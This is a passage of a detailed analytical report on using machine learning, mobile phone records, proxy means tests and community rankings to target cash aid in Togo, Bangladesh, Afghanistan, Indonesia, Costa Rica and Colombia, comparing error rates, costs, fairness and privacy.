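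The Sri Lankan study also found a problem with the label. It defined the poorest divisions by a census index of household assets, but the index identified only 17 of the 25 larger districts with the most consumption poverty. A model that reproduced the index perfectly would still have missed the other eight. The study also counts every division equally, so its percentages are shares of divisions, which may differ from shares of poor people.

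Togo also needed the map to rank rural cantons against one another, which is harder to do with satellite data than telling towns apart from countryside. Much of the accuracy of satellite maps comes from that easier distinction, according to earlier work cited in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026).

Even a perfect map would have left out most poor people, because the eligible cantons contained only about 15% of the country's registered voters. If those cantons had a similar share of the population, more than two-thirds of Togo's poor lived elsewhere and could not receive the rural payments, regardless of their scores.

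### Turning phone records into a score

Togo's two mobile operators supplied records of who called or texted whom, when, for how long and through which tower, along with mobile data use and mobile money transactions (payments between accounts held on phones). The records excluded the content of calls and messages. The researchers used them to calculate about a thousand features for each subscriber, such as the number of different contacts, the balance of incoming and outgoing calls, distance travelled between towers, time spent on international calls and average mobile money balance.

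The researchers needed poverty labels to train the model on these features. In September 2020, interviewers phoned subscribers who appeared to live in the eligible cantons and completed 8,915 usable interviews. A three-hour consumption interview was not feasible by phone, so the researchers asked about twelve assets and household traits and used a PMT fitted to the 2018–19 survey to estimate consumption from the answers. The phone model was then trained to predict these estimates rather than measured consumption.

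The PMT explained 48% of the variation in consumption nationwide. A version fitted only to rural households explained 17%, so the label was probably a weak guide to who was poorest within the countryside. The phone model's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the label, so they explained about 17% of its variation.

The algorithm was gradient boosting, the same type as the XGBoost that Yamin tried. Its most useful features were the places where people made their calls, followed by calling at night, mobile data use and mobile money. A model that used only the places reached a correlation of 0.35. A good part of the phone-based targeting is therefore finer geographic targeting.

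The label also determined which kind of hardship counted. Like Kenya's formula after a bad harvest, the PMT would not have classed a market trader as poorer if she lost her income in the lockdown but kept her possessions. This was consistent with the rural phase's stated aim of reaching the poorest people, but a poor match for Novissi's original aim of helping those hit hardest by the lockdown.

Subscribers qualified if the model estimated that they consumed less than $1.25 a day. These were the poorest 29%, the share the budget could cover. Women received 8,620 CFA francs a month (about $15.50) and men received 7,450 (about $13), for five months (Aiken 2024, *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data*). Between November 2020 and August 2021, 138,589 people received payments.

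### How many poor people the model found

In the 2022 study, phone-based targeting produced 4–21% fewer exclusion errors than the geographic options the government had considered, but 9–35% more than methods that need a full registry of households. These are relative differences, and exclusion error rates were high under every method.

The researchers ran two simulations. One used the 2020 phone survey to reproduce the rural programme, with the PMT as the true measure of poverty. The other used the 2018–19 survey to simulate a hypothetical nationwide programme, with measured consumption as the true measure. In both, each method selected 29% of people, and the exclusion error was the share of the poorest 29% that it missed.

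| Method | Rural programme | Imagined national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | not tested | 40% |
| PMT | not tested | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

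The 21% is the fall from 67% to 53% in the rural programme, or 14 percentage points. The 4% is the fall from 52% to 50% in the national programme, or 2 points. In the rural areas, the phone model did 8 points better than the better of the two geographic options, which was to pay everyone in the poorest prefectures. The 9% and 35% are increases to 50%, from 46% and 37% respectively.

Both registry figures come from the national simulation, so they don't show how a registry would have performed in the 100 cantons. The asset index did no better there than random choice, but it was crude. It was built from ten assets and depended mostly on toilets, radios and motorcycles.

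The phone model's inclusion error in the rural simulation was also 53%, but most of the recipients outside the target group were probably still poor. By the PMT's estimate, 76% of the subscribers surveyed for the rural programme lived on less than $1.90 a day, the international poverty line at the time.

The 53% exclusion error is probably too low. The researchers judged the phone model against the same PMT it was trained to predict. In the national simulation, every method looked more accurate when judged against the PMT than against measured consumption. The simulations also left out people without active phones. In the 2018–19 survey, households that gave no phone number consumed $1.75 a day per person, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. Leaving them out doesn't make the comparison with geographic targeting unfair, because Novissi paid through phones and would have missed those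 households under any rule.

The PMT's 37% also understates its error in practice, because the researchers fitted and tested it on the same fresh survey. Aiken notes that real registries go five to eight years between updates. If errors rise by 1.7 percentage points a year, as Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock estimated, a registry of that age would miss about 46% to 51% of the poor, which is about as many as a fresh phone model misses.

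Phone models also become less accurate as their data gets older. When the researchers used a model and phone records from the earlier survey period, errors in the rural simulation rose by 5 to 7 points, which would eliminate most of the gain over paying the poorest prefectures. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019. The method worked in Togo partly because the researchers finished their survey weeks before the payments began.

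The strongest argument for using phone records is speed. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, a summary by a research network whose members worked on Novissi, reports that a similar system in the Malawian city of Mzuzu in 2025 cut the time to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half. The accuracy of such systems in cities is less certain. Across Malawi's five largest cities, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between phone-based predictions and an asset index, compared with 0.59 for Togo as a whole.

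### Where a poor household could drop out

A wrong score was the last of several ways to miss out. Take a poor family living in one of the 100 cantons.

Applicants needed access to a phone. In 2018–19, 77% of rural households had at least one, but only 33% of rural women owned one, compared with 71% of rural men. Several people could register through the same phone if each had a SIM card. Each applicant also needed a voter card, which about 87% of adults had.

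Someone in the family also had to hear about Novissi and dial in. The programme advertised by radio, by text message and through community leaders. About 40% of the registered voters in eligible cantons tried to apply. The form had five questions and worked on the most basic phones, but it required some reading. Only 72% of those who started it finished, and registering took four attempts on average.

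The model could score only subscribers who had made a call or sent a text between March and September 2020, but 27% of the SIM cards registered in the first two months had no such record. The researchers suspect that many people had bought a new card to apply, or had registered relatives on spare cards they seldom used.

Multiplying these shares gives a rough estimate of how many poor adults passed every step. The share of voters who applied already reflects people without phones, so the table has no separate row for phone ownership. For the score, the table uses the 61% success rate that Aiken and colleagues measured among poor people who had a voter card and completed the form, which is higher than the 47% for poor subscribers in general.

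| Step | Share who pass | Left from 1,000 poor adults |
|---|---|---|
| Has a voter card | 87% | 870 |
| Tries to apply | 40% | 351 |
| Completes the form | 72% | 253 |
| Has a phone history | 73% | 185 |
| Scores below the cutoff | 61% | 113 |

If nearly everyone had a phone history, as normal turnover of SIM cards would suggest, the final number would be about 150. The calculation assumes that poor adults applied and finished the form at the same rates as everyone else. Among phone users, applicants were somewhat poorer than average, but people without phones were poorer still. The calculation also covers only the first months. The programme later paid many more people, and *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (Kahn, Pere and colleagues, 2024) describes it as covering the 200 poorest cantons, so it may have expanded to more areas.

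Even so, the table suggests that more people missed out because they didn't apply than because of the model's errors. With a perfect score, 185 of the 1,000 would have been paid instead of 113. If every voter had applied, about 280 would have been paid even with the flawed score, provided the budget could cover them.

Refused applicants received a text message telling them they were not eligible at this time. A family in Kenya can dispute whether it owns a bicycle, but Novissi's applicants had given no answers about their circumstances to correct, and nobody could manually check a score built from a thousand features. A simpler rule, such as paying those who spend least on calls, would have been easier to explain, but it was much less accurate, and people might have learned to manipulate it.

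### The fairness audit

Aiken and colleagues checked whether the phone model treated some groups worse than others, comparing households by the head's sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They found small differences in accuracy but no group that the model consistently ranked as much richer or poorer than it was. Every method had some gaps between groups, and geographic targeting had the largest, presumably because ethnic and religious groups are concentrated in particular regions.

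The audit is somewhat reassuring, but it can't support the broader claim in J-PAL's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data* that the algorithm did not unfairly exclude women or any ethnic, religious or age group. One reason is the audit's choice of measures.

One measure subtracted a group's poverty rate from the rate at which the model selected its members. Poor households that the model correctly selects count in both rates and cancel out, which leaves

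(non-poor households selected − poor households missed) / size of the group.

The result is zero whenever the two mistakes are equally common, however common they are. In a group of 100 households of which 30 are poor, a model that selected 30 households that were not poor would miss every poor household and still get a perfect score of zero.

The other measure compared each household's predicted rank with its true rank. It has a similar weakness when only the middle of a group's results is considered, because a model can rank the group's poor members too high and its richer members too low, and the errors will balance. Lighthouse Reports' test in Kenya looked only at poor households, so it comes closer to what a poor family would want to know.

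The audit also covered a different population from the one Novissi paid. The 2020 phone survey lacked some of the details the audit needed, so the researchers used the 2018–19 national survey and a model trained on it. That survey recorded one phone number per household without noting whose it was. The comparison by sex is therefore between households headed by women and those headed by men, and the phone may have belonged to someone other than the head.

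Finally, the audit included only people with phones, so it missed the widest gap between the sexes, which arose before any scoring. Rural men were more than twice as likely as rural women to own a phone, and women made up only 23% of the people who answered the 2020 phone survey. Even if the model treats female subscribers fairly, most rural women can enter the programme only by borrowing a phone.

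### Consent and exposure

The researchers asked the people they surveyed for permission to link their answers to their phone records, but the finished model scored all 5.8 million subscribers on both networks, most of whom had neither answered a survey nor applied for anything. An operator's agreement to share records does not establish that its subscribers consented, as Algama and colleagues point out about their own Sri Lankan data. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes, which protects people only partly, because a record of someone's movements can be enough to identify them. Asking every subscriber for consent would not have been simple. When Kahn and colleagues first interviewed rural Togolese by phone, many did not know what the records contained, and some thought they included the content of calls. The team then used pictures to explain the data and interviewed 32 villagers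 about privacy in person. The villagers worried less about surveillance than privacy experts do, and more about shame, jealous neighbours and losing control over their own affairs. Coding phone numbers does not address those worries, because receiving an anti-poverty payment itself reveals that someone is poor, as Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) observe in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*. Paying everyone in an area singles out nobody within it. In Jacobsen and Kohli's mathematical model, it also does more good than choosing individuals when budgets are small, data are expensive and individual need is hard to predict. Adding a formal privacy guarantee has little effect on which approach does more good.

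### Whether the payments helped

The rural phase included a randomised trial, reported in *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025) and described in detail in Aiken's dissertation. In the first three months, 49,083 people registered and qualified. A random 27,673 of them got five monthly payments starting immediately. The other 21,410 got the same total from June 2021, without being told in advance. In May 2021, before the second group was paid, interviewers phoned people from both groups. They completed 9,511 interviews, 39% of the numbers they called, and the response rate was about the same in each group.

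The payments improved food security by 0.06 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07. If food security followed a normal distribution, a typical recipient would have moved from the 50th percentile to between the 52nd and the 53rd. Recipients also rated their own economic position 0.04 standard deviations higher, but this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The trial found no clear effect on financial health (including savings), access to health care or how much people worked.

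These gains were small, as were the payments. The people in the survey consumed about $1.31 a day, or $39 a month, by the PMT's estimate. A payment of $13 to $15.50 is on average more than a third of one person's monthly consumption, but only about 7% of a family's if five people share it. Cash programmes elsewhere during the pandemic mostly paid more and had effects of similar size.

Everyone in the trial had already scored below the cutoff, and the trial compared those who had been paid with those who had not. It therefore measured the effect of the money, but it can't show whether the programme reached vulnerable households, although J-PAL takes the gains as a sign that it did. Nor can it show whether a different group of recipients would have gained more. Within the trial, the poorer participants did not benefit noticeably more than the others, though they were all fairly poor to begin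 with.

### Why the phone records missed the improvement

A model that can predict poverty from phone records might also be able to measure whether a programme works, without the expense of a second survey. The researchers tried this with two sets of models, one trained on the survey from before the payments and the other on the survey from afterwards. They used each set to predict how all the participants were doing after the payments, then compared the two groups of participants.

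| Outcome | Effect in the survey | Phone models trained before | Phone models trained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.064 | −0.003 | 0.005 |
| Mental health | 0.072 | not available | 0.028 |
| Own view of economic position | 0.040 | −0.013 | 0.001 |
| All outcomes combined | 0.061 | not available | 0.015 |

*Effects in standard deviations.*

Nearly all of the phone-based estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for mental health came closest to succeeding, but it was less than half the effect measured by survey and only borderline statistically significant. The models trained beforehand also predicted that recipients consumed $0.007 a day less than the comparison group, a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction.

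The payments changed how people used their phones. Recipients made more calls, had more contacts and used their phones on more days. Of 824 features, 35% differed between the groups at the usual 5% threshold, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But a model trained on data from a single moment learns what distinguishes richer people from poorer ones, and a payment doesn't change most of those differences.

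Suppose people in one district consume $1.00 a day on average and people in another $1.60. A model can predict someone's consumption fairly well using only which towers carry their calls. If a payment then raises consumption from $1.00 to $1.10 for a family in the poorer district, the family still lives in the same place and uses the same towers, so the prediction stays at about $1.00. That prediction helps rank the family against people in the other district, but it can't be used to track the family's consumption over time.

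Real outcomes in Togo fit this account. Aiken found that the ratio of variation between cantons to variation within them was between 8 and 15 for the PMT, but only 1.3 to 2.1 for food security, mental health and the other outcomes. Hunger and distress are spread much more evenly across cantons than lasting poverty is, so location does little to help a model predict them.

The programme's own targeting removed much of the variation that the phone model relied on. Phone predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with consumption across all of Togo, but only 0.31 among rural households. The trial covered an even narrower group, rural people whom a phone model had already scored as poor.

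For food security, the model trained after the payments had an R-squared of 0.008. If a payment improved recipients' food security and made their phone records look like those of people already at that higher level, the average prediction would rise by only the true improvement multiplied by the R-squared, because regression pulls predictions toward the mean. That rise is less than 1% of the true improvement, far too little to detect even with 49,000 participants.

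Noise in the survey answers can't be the main explanation, because the survey did find effects. The researchers also knew exactly who had been paid, and they trained a model to predict this from phone use. Given a random recipient and a random non-recipient, the model correctly identified the recipient about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When mobile money records, which show the payments arriving, were included, it was right almost every time.

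The published version of the trial also reports that combining the predictions with survey answers collected after the payments gives estimates similar to those from the survey alone. This could still be useful, but it requires the follow-up survey that the phone records were supposed to replace.

The same pattern appears outside Togo. In data from Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues found correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 between predictions from phone records and household assets. For food security the highest correlation in any country was 0.17, and for income it was practically zero. They had only one round of surveys from each country, so they could not test whether phone records track changes over time.

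In 2022, Aiken and colleagues suggested that a future model might identify the people whose consumption had fallen most in a crisis. The trial makes this look difficult, but it is not a direct test. A flood or a lockdown can change a family's life far more than $15 a month does, and earlier studies have found that phone use responds to such shocks. Still, a programme that reran Novissi's model every few months would mostly find the same people in the same places, and would probably fail to detect which families had recovered and which had just lost their income.

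## Bangladesh: phone data, asset surveys and neighbours compared

Togo used phone records because it had no list of poor households and no time to make one. A government with more time can send enumerators to every home, or ask neighbours which households are poorest. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods on the same households in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh that hosts many Rohingya refugees.

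The comparison took place during a real aid programme in Bangladesh. GiveDirectly, which also worked on Togo's rural payments, gave about $300 each to 22,000 households. It aimed to reach the poorest 21% and used phone records to choose the recipients.

### Three rankings of the same households

In early 2023, enumerators visited about 106,000 households in 201 villages for a 15-minute census interview, which collected phone numbers and some facts about the home. A longer survey measured the consumption of 5,006 households in 180 neighbourhoods. The researchers used surveyed consumption as the ground truth for judging every method.

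The proxy means test (PMT) used 45 traits from the longer survey. The phone model used five months of records from all four mobile operators, which the researchers turned into 1,578 features. Like the Togo model, it used gradient boosting, but it was trained to predict measured consumption instead of a PMT's estimate of it. The most informative single feature, the average amount people paid when they topped up their phones, had a correlation of only 0.19 with consumption.

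The community-based targeting followed a procedure used by BRAC, a large Bangladeshi development organisation. In each neighbourhood, 12 to 25 residents from different backgrounds met and arranged cards representing the households along a string in order of socio-economic status. They knew that each household in the poorest fifth would receive about $9.

| Method | Exclusion error | Correlation with consumption rank |
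|---|---|---|
| PMT | 48% | 0.65 |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | 58% | 0.51 |
| Index of household assets | 60% | 0.46 |
| Phone model | 68% | 0.23 |
| Private ratings by neighbours and the household itself | 69% | 0.32 |
| Neighbours' meeting | 74% | 0.15 |
| Everyone in the poorest unions (small administrative areas) | 76% | 0.09 |
| Random choice | 79% | 0.00 |

When a programme has as many places as there are poor households, inclusion and exclusion errors are equal. The phone model did 11 percentage points better than random choice, while the proxy means test (PMT) did 31 points better. The phone model's weak result is probably due in part to the programme covering only three sub-districts, where living standards vary less than across a whole country.

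The comparison favours the PMT somewhat. Its data on household traits came from the same survey as the consumption figures, which Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues describe as a best case for the PMT. The neighbours met in November, eight months after the survey, and some households' circumstances had presumably changed by then. But the delay probably explains only a little of their poor result. In the March survey, each household also privately rated eight others, and those ratings, excluding self-ratings, still missed 72% of the poor.

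In Cox's Bazar, proxy means tests (PMTs) had an error rate 35% lower, in relative terms, than community-based targeting. Earlier comparisons found a much smaller gap, which Aiken's dissertation puts at 10–13%.

GiveDirectly could also have ranked households by the scorecard, which missed 58% of the poor, instead of by phone records, which missed 68%. The census had already covered eight of the scorecard's ten questions for every household, so GiveDirectly needed to add only two.

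### When a cheaper ranking is worth it

The PMT cost $1.25 per household screened and the neighbours' meetings $2.33, plus some fixed costs. Scoring one more household with the phone model cost almost nothing. Both the PMT and the phone model also needed the consumption survey, which cost $46,600.

Suppose a programme has $5 million, screens 100,000 households and pays 21,000 of them. These are roughly the figures for GiveDirectly's programme.

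| | PMT | Phone model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of screening | $177,900 | $46,600 |
| Payment to each recipient | $229 | $236 |
| Recipients among the poorest 21% | 10,920 | 6,720 |
| Total paid to those recipients | $2.5 million | $1.6 million |

The phone model saves $131,300, which adds $7 to each payment. But about $900,000 less reaches the poorest 21%, so the saving is not worthwhile.

The result changes when a similar budget has to cover the whole country. Bangladesh has 41 million households, and its government's cash programmes typically have budgets of $10 million to $300 million. A PMT would use about $51 million of a $100 million budget, leaving $49 million for payments. If the error rates from Cox's Bazar held nationwide, about $25 million of that would reach the poorest 21%. The phone model would leave nearly the whole $100 million for payments, and $32 million would reach the same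 group. At $4 per household, the median cost in published studies, a PMT covering every household would cost $164 million, more than the entire budget.

The deciding figure is the budget per household screened, b. Ignoring fixed costs, the PMT sends more money to the poorest 21% when

0.52 × (b − 1.25) > 0.32 × b,

which means when b is above $3.25. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues use a more refined measure of benefit, in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household that consumes half as much. This measure also gives some credit for payments to people just above the cutoff. It puts the break-even point at $4, or at $15 if the PMT costs $4 per household. For GiveDirectly's programme, the PMT achieved 58.5% of the benefit of perfect targeting, compared with 45.1% for the phone model, 38.8% for the neighbours' meetings and 32.6% for random choice.

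In the same calculation for Togo, phone records achieve 68.1% of the possible benefit and the PMT 65.7%. The paper attributes this partly to a higher screening cost in Togo of $4 per household, but its total of $311,650 for screening 207,000 households matches the Bangladeshi cost of $1.25. The result also depends on how benefit is measured. With the paper's error rates and costs, the PMT would have sent about $3.0 million to the poorest 29% of households, and the phone model about $2.5 million. The PMT also does better on the paper's own measure if it gives much more weight to the very poorest. The Togolese data also overstate the phone model's performance because they leave out households without a matched phone number.

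For Togo, the break-even budget is $51 per household with a $4 PMT. The researchers compared both break-even budgets, $15 and $51, with the total social assistance budgets of 95 countries. Ten countries spent less than $15 per household, so phone records would be preferable on either figure. Another 19 spent between $15 and $51, and in the remaining 66 the PMT was preferable either way. The paper therefore estimates that phone-based targeting would be best for up to 30% of countries' programmes.

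That estimate assumes that each country screens everyone afresh for a single year's spending. If a $4 survey were used for three years, its annual cost would be close to $1.25, and the break-even points would fall to roughly $4 and $31. Based on the paper's list of budgets, phone records would then be preferable in 7 to 19 countries instead of 10 to 29. These figures don't account for the accuracy the PMT loses as its data age. Sharing one household registry among several programmes would further reduce each programme's cost.

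The near-zero cost of phone-based targeting also depends on nobody having to visit households. In Cox's Bazar, enumerators visited them to collect phone numbers and register people for the programme. The paper uses that census to estimate the cost of a PMT but includes none of the census cost in its estimate for the phone model. Phone-based targeting saves this money only where people can enrol and give consent remotely, as in Togo, where applicants enrolled through their phones.

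### Households without phones

About 6% of the surveyed households in Cox's Bazar had no phone score, because they had no phone, did not consent or gave a number that matched no records. The researchers ranked them last, so any poor household among them would certainly miss out. This probably had little effect on overall accuracy, because households without phones were not poorer on average. They consumed $6.49 per person a day, adjusted for local prices, compared with $6.15 for households with phones.

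Lacking a phone was a much stronger sign of poverty in northern Afghanistan than in Bangladesh. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) studied a government programme that gave "ultra-poor" households a $1,688 package of cash, training and a productive asset. To qualify, a household had to be among the poorest in a village ranking and meet at least three of six conditions, such as having no adult man who earned an income. In the 80 villages surveyed, 28% of ultra-poor households had no phone, compared with 12% of the others.

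The study's main test used 535 households with records from one large operator. The survey had deliberately included extra ultra-poor households, so they made up 27% of this group. The phone model missed 58% of the ultra-poor households, a ranking by surveyed consumption missed 55%, and an index of assets missed 51%. Random choice would have missed 73%. With so few households, the gaps between the three methods are within the margin of error. A combination of all three missed 45%. In Bangladesh, adding phone data to the PMT did not improve it.

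The results were much worse when Aiken and colleagues added households without phones and weighted the data to match the villages. About 5.5% of households in this weighted sample were ultra-poor. If a programme had places for 5.5% of households, ranking those without phones last would miss 88% of the ultra-poor. Across all possible cutoffs, that ranking was hardly better than chance. It would rank a random ultra-poor household as poorer than a random other household only 51% of the time.

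The researchers also tried putting phoneless households first, which raised that figure to 68%. They describe the phone-based approach as still working well under this rule. But about 16% of households had no phone and there were places for only 5.5%, so a lottery among phoneless households would have filled every place, and the phone model would have selected nobody. In the same test, the asset index missed 90% of the ultra-poor and surveyed consumption missed 85%, so no method was good at finding such a small group.

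Saving money was also a weak reason to use phone records in this programme. Benefits came to about $100 per household screened, and a PMT would have added about 4% to that cost.

### Error, or another idea of need

In Bangladesh, surveyed consumption was the benchmark for judging the other methods. In Afghanistan it was one of the methods being tested, and it missed more than half of the households that villagers and officials had identified as ultra-poor. When neighbours' rankings disagree with a consumption survey, the rankings could therefore be wrong about who consumes least, or they could be measuring something other than consumption.

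In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues tested these explanations with a field experiment in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods. They randomly assigned each neighbourhood to a PMT, a community meeting or a hybrid, in which residents ranked every household at a meeting and the government then applied the PMT to the lowest-ranked households. About 30% of households received a single payment of about $3.

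Measured against the consumption cutoff, the PMT misclassified 30% of all households and the meetings misclassified 33%. Most of the meetings' additional mistakes involved households near the cutoff, and the meetings were at least as good at finding the very poor. In a simulation with payments of about $10 a month, the PMT reduced the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% and the meetings reduced it to 32.0%. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

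The researchers then compared both rankings with other measures of need, which they had collected before the experiment.

| Correlation with | PMT | Community meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Households' ratings of their own poverty | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The meetings' rankings matched consumption less well but matched people's own sense of their poverty better, so carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation. The neighbours also knew things about consumption that the PMT did not capture, since their private rankings helped predict it even after the researchers accounted for every trait in the PMT. They tended to rank widowed households as poorer than their consumption implied and to give more weight to a household's ability to earn. A widow may eat as well as her neighbours this month because relatives are helping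 her, so a consumption survey would not count her as needy.

This is a specification problem. The neighbours did slightly worse than the PMT at choosing recipients if the programme's aim is to raise current consumption. But if the aim is to protect people who could not support themselves, consumption may be the wrong label, and even a PMT that predicted it perfectly would miss some of the people the programme is for.

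Some of the disagreement, however, was ordinary error. Ranking a neighbourhood took 1.7 hours on average, and the researchers shuffled the order in which each meeting considered the households. The first household was 5.6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than the last, although this estimate is imprecise. Neighbours did slightly better than the PMT early in the meeting.

In Bangladesh, error seems to explain more of the meetings' poor results. The meetings there also favoured widows and widowers, who were about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than otherwise similar households. But the meetings also did worse than the PMT at matching people's ratings of their own wealth, with a correlation of 0.20 against 0.44. They did poorly even within neighbourhoods, so the problem was not that neighbours could not compare their own area with others. When Aiken, Ashraf and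 colleagues looked for the poorest 21% within each neighbourhood, the meetings missed 74% of them, the phone model 72% and the PMT 57%.

### What people thought of the selection

Indonesians preferred the meetings. Where a meeting had chosen the recipients, 94% of neighbourhood heads called the method appropriate, compared with 57% under the PMT. Complaint boxes collected an average of 0.6 complaints per neighbourhood where meetings were used and 1.7 under the PMT. Such discontent can disrupt a programme. Over 2,000 village officials had refused to take part in Indonesia's national cash programme because of anger about its lists, which relied partly on a PMT.

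In half the neighbourhoods with meetings, only a few local leaders could attend, yet satisfaction was just as high, so attending does not seem to be what satisfied people. Households were no more satisfied with the hybrid than with the PMT, so letting a formula overrule the neighbours may lose most of the goodwill that a meeting creates.

The leaders-only meetings were also a test for favouritism. They made no more errors than the open ones, and leaders and their relatives were less likely to be chosen in community meetings than under the PMT. This is only partly reassuring, because with $3 at stake, leaders had little to gain from favouritism.

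In Indonesia, meetings cost $65 per neighbourhood and the PMT cost $146. Counting the value of residents' time narrows the gap, bringing the costs to $110 and $153. In Bangladesh, meetings were the more expensive method even without counting participants' time, which would nearly double the cost of the meetings.

A follow-up survey in Cox's Bazar also found that people preferred the meetings. Of the respondents, 58% were satisfied with how the meetings chose recipients and 79% thought the process fair, compared with 32% and 45% for the phone model. Payment size can't explain the preference, because the phone model allocated payments of $300 and the meetings payments of $9. But the programme had told residents almost nothing about how phone-based selection worked. The paper prints ten randomly chosen answers to a question about it, and none of the ten people could explain how GiveDirectly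 had picked recipients. Respondents may therefore have objected more to the secrecy than to the use of phone records. Most also approved of the meetings even though the meetings missed three-quarters of the poor.

### How much freedom to give local leaders

The trial registration *Evaluating alternative targeting of social assistance in fragile settings* describes a recent experiment in which local leaders in 180 Ethiopian communities ranked households by need and divided a lump sum among them. The researchers randomly varied the size of the budget, the leaders' freedom to choose, and whether the money was real or hypothetical.

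*Who gets what?*, an October 2026 summary from the International Food Policy Research Institute, reports that leaders with more freedom reached more of the poorer and conflict-affected households that fixed rules tended to miss. Favouritism was a greater risk when the money was real, when budgets were larger and when leaders had less freedom.

When the budget was smaller, leaders mostly kept the same households on the list and reduced the payments. The calculations for Bangladesh don't allow for this response because they fix the share of households paid at 21%. Spreading the money more widely lowers the exclusion error, but it can leave the poorest with much less.

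## Costa Rica and Colombia: more accurate models and unequal errors

Unlike Togo in 2020, Costa Rica and Colombia had national registries of households for social programmes, so researchers could study how much a better model would improve the choice among those households. In simulations, machine learning cut both exclusion and inclusion errors from about 30% to 24% in Costa Rica, and from about 38% to 28% in Colombia. Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, take these figures from a 2020 study by Alejandro Noriega-Campero and colleagues.

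The simulated programmes had as many places as there were poor people, which was 22% of the population in Costa Rica and 28% in Colombia. The models were trained to predict household income, not consumption. The inclusion error is the share of recipients who are not poor, rather than the share of non-poor households that receive aid, according to *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), an Indonesian study that uses the same formulas.

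*Tax data for social good* (Pentland, 2021), a set of slides by one of the study's co-authors, puts the gain in Colombia at 920,000 more poor people covered on the same budget. The slides report a 21% fall in errors, but a fall from 38% to 28% is a 26% reduction. The two accounts may compare different versions of the model.

### Better descriptions of the same households

Noriega-Campero and colleagues changed the data as well as the algorithm. They pooled several years of surveys into samples of 22,000 in Costa Rica and 462,000 in Colombia, and matched the answers to government records of verified income. They also built new variables from the existing answers. A survey has one row of data per family member, but a PMT needs one row per household, so experts usually pick a few summaries, such as the schooling of the household head. The researchers added averages, most common values and entropies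 (a measure of how varied the members are) for traits such as age and education. They also used a neural network to compress each household's individual data into a single number.

The old approach was quantile regression on the experts' variables, and the most accurate was gradient boosting on all the variables. Switching to gradient boosting with the experts' variables reduced errors only modestly. Adding the new variables to the old regression reduced errors more, achieving over half of the improvement from making both changes. Much of the gain therefore came from variables that described households better, although a neural network generated some of them.

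Prosperia, the company Noriega-Campero works with, ranks an up-to-date survey as the most important factor in accuracy, followed by the quality and number of variables, and then by new features and the choice of algorithm. The ranking is more believable because Prosperia builds these models for governments and so has little reason to play down the algorithm.

Grosh and colleagues report that Costa Rica adopted the new models and Colombia did not. But in an undated post, Noriega-Campero lists Colombia among four countries where the team has implemented such algorithms. Both could be right, because the fourth version of SISBEN, Colombia's household registry and score, uses machine learning, with separate models by department and by urban or rural area.

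A model can only score households that someone has registered. *Equity and Cash Transfers in Brazil Colombia Mexico* (American Institutes for Research, 2026) recommends that governments explore artificial intelligence to reduce exclusion errors. It also recommends permanent registration points and better communication in remote areas, which would help unregistered families.

### A score that is harder to explain

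With an ordinary PMT, an official can read the weights and tell a family that its piped water raised its score, but gradient boosting has no comparable list of weights. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that every model simple enough to read was substantially less accurate. The researchers kept the complex model and built a second tool to explain its decisions.

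The tool changes a household's traits, one or two at a time, and records how much the predicted income changes. This can go wrong when traits depend on one another. If the tool changes a family's number of children to zero but leaves the age of its youngest child at two, the model predicts income for a family that cannot exist, and the result is unreliable. Carrillo and colleagues therefore draw replacement values from real households and add rules about which values can occur together.

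They also group the effects under headings such as housing, goods and occupation, because the model's actual inputs would mean nothing to an applicant. A social worker can show a family that its housing raised its score, but neither of them can check or dispute the single number that the neural network produced.

### One cutoff, two groups

In *Human and artificial intelligence in decision systems for social development*, the doctoral thesis connected with the study, Noriega Campero (2019) found that both the old system and the more accurate new models produced unequal errors across subgroups of the population.

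An invented example shows how a more accurate model can do this. Suppose there are 1,000 rural households, 400 of them poor, and 1,000 urban households, 200 of them poor. A programme has 600 places. The recorded traits, such as housing and schooling, are distributed identically in both areas and explain half of the variation in income within each. If incomes and predictions follow normal distributions, three rules give the following results.

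| Rule | Area | Selected | Poor households selected | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location left out, one cutoff | Rural | 300 | 228 | 43% | 24% |
| | Urban | 300 | 144 | 28% | 52% |
| Location included, one cutoff | Rural | 438 | 296 | 26% | 32% |
| | Urban | 162 | 99 | 51% | 39% |
| Location included, separate cutoffs | Rural | 355 | 258 | 36% | 27% |
| | Urban | 245 | 129 | 36% | 47% |

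A model that ignores location selects 30% of rural households and 30% of urban households, but it misses 43% of the rural poor and 28% of the urban poor. Adding location lets the programme reach 395 poor households instead of 372. However, the model now predicts a higher income for every urban household, including the poor ones, so it misses half of the urban poor, which puts them at a disadvantage instead of the rural poor. Poor Kenyan households with electricity had the same problem.

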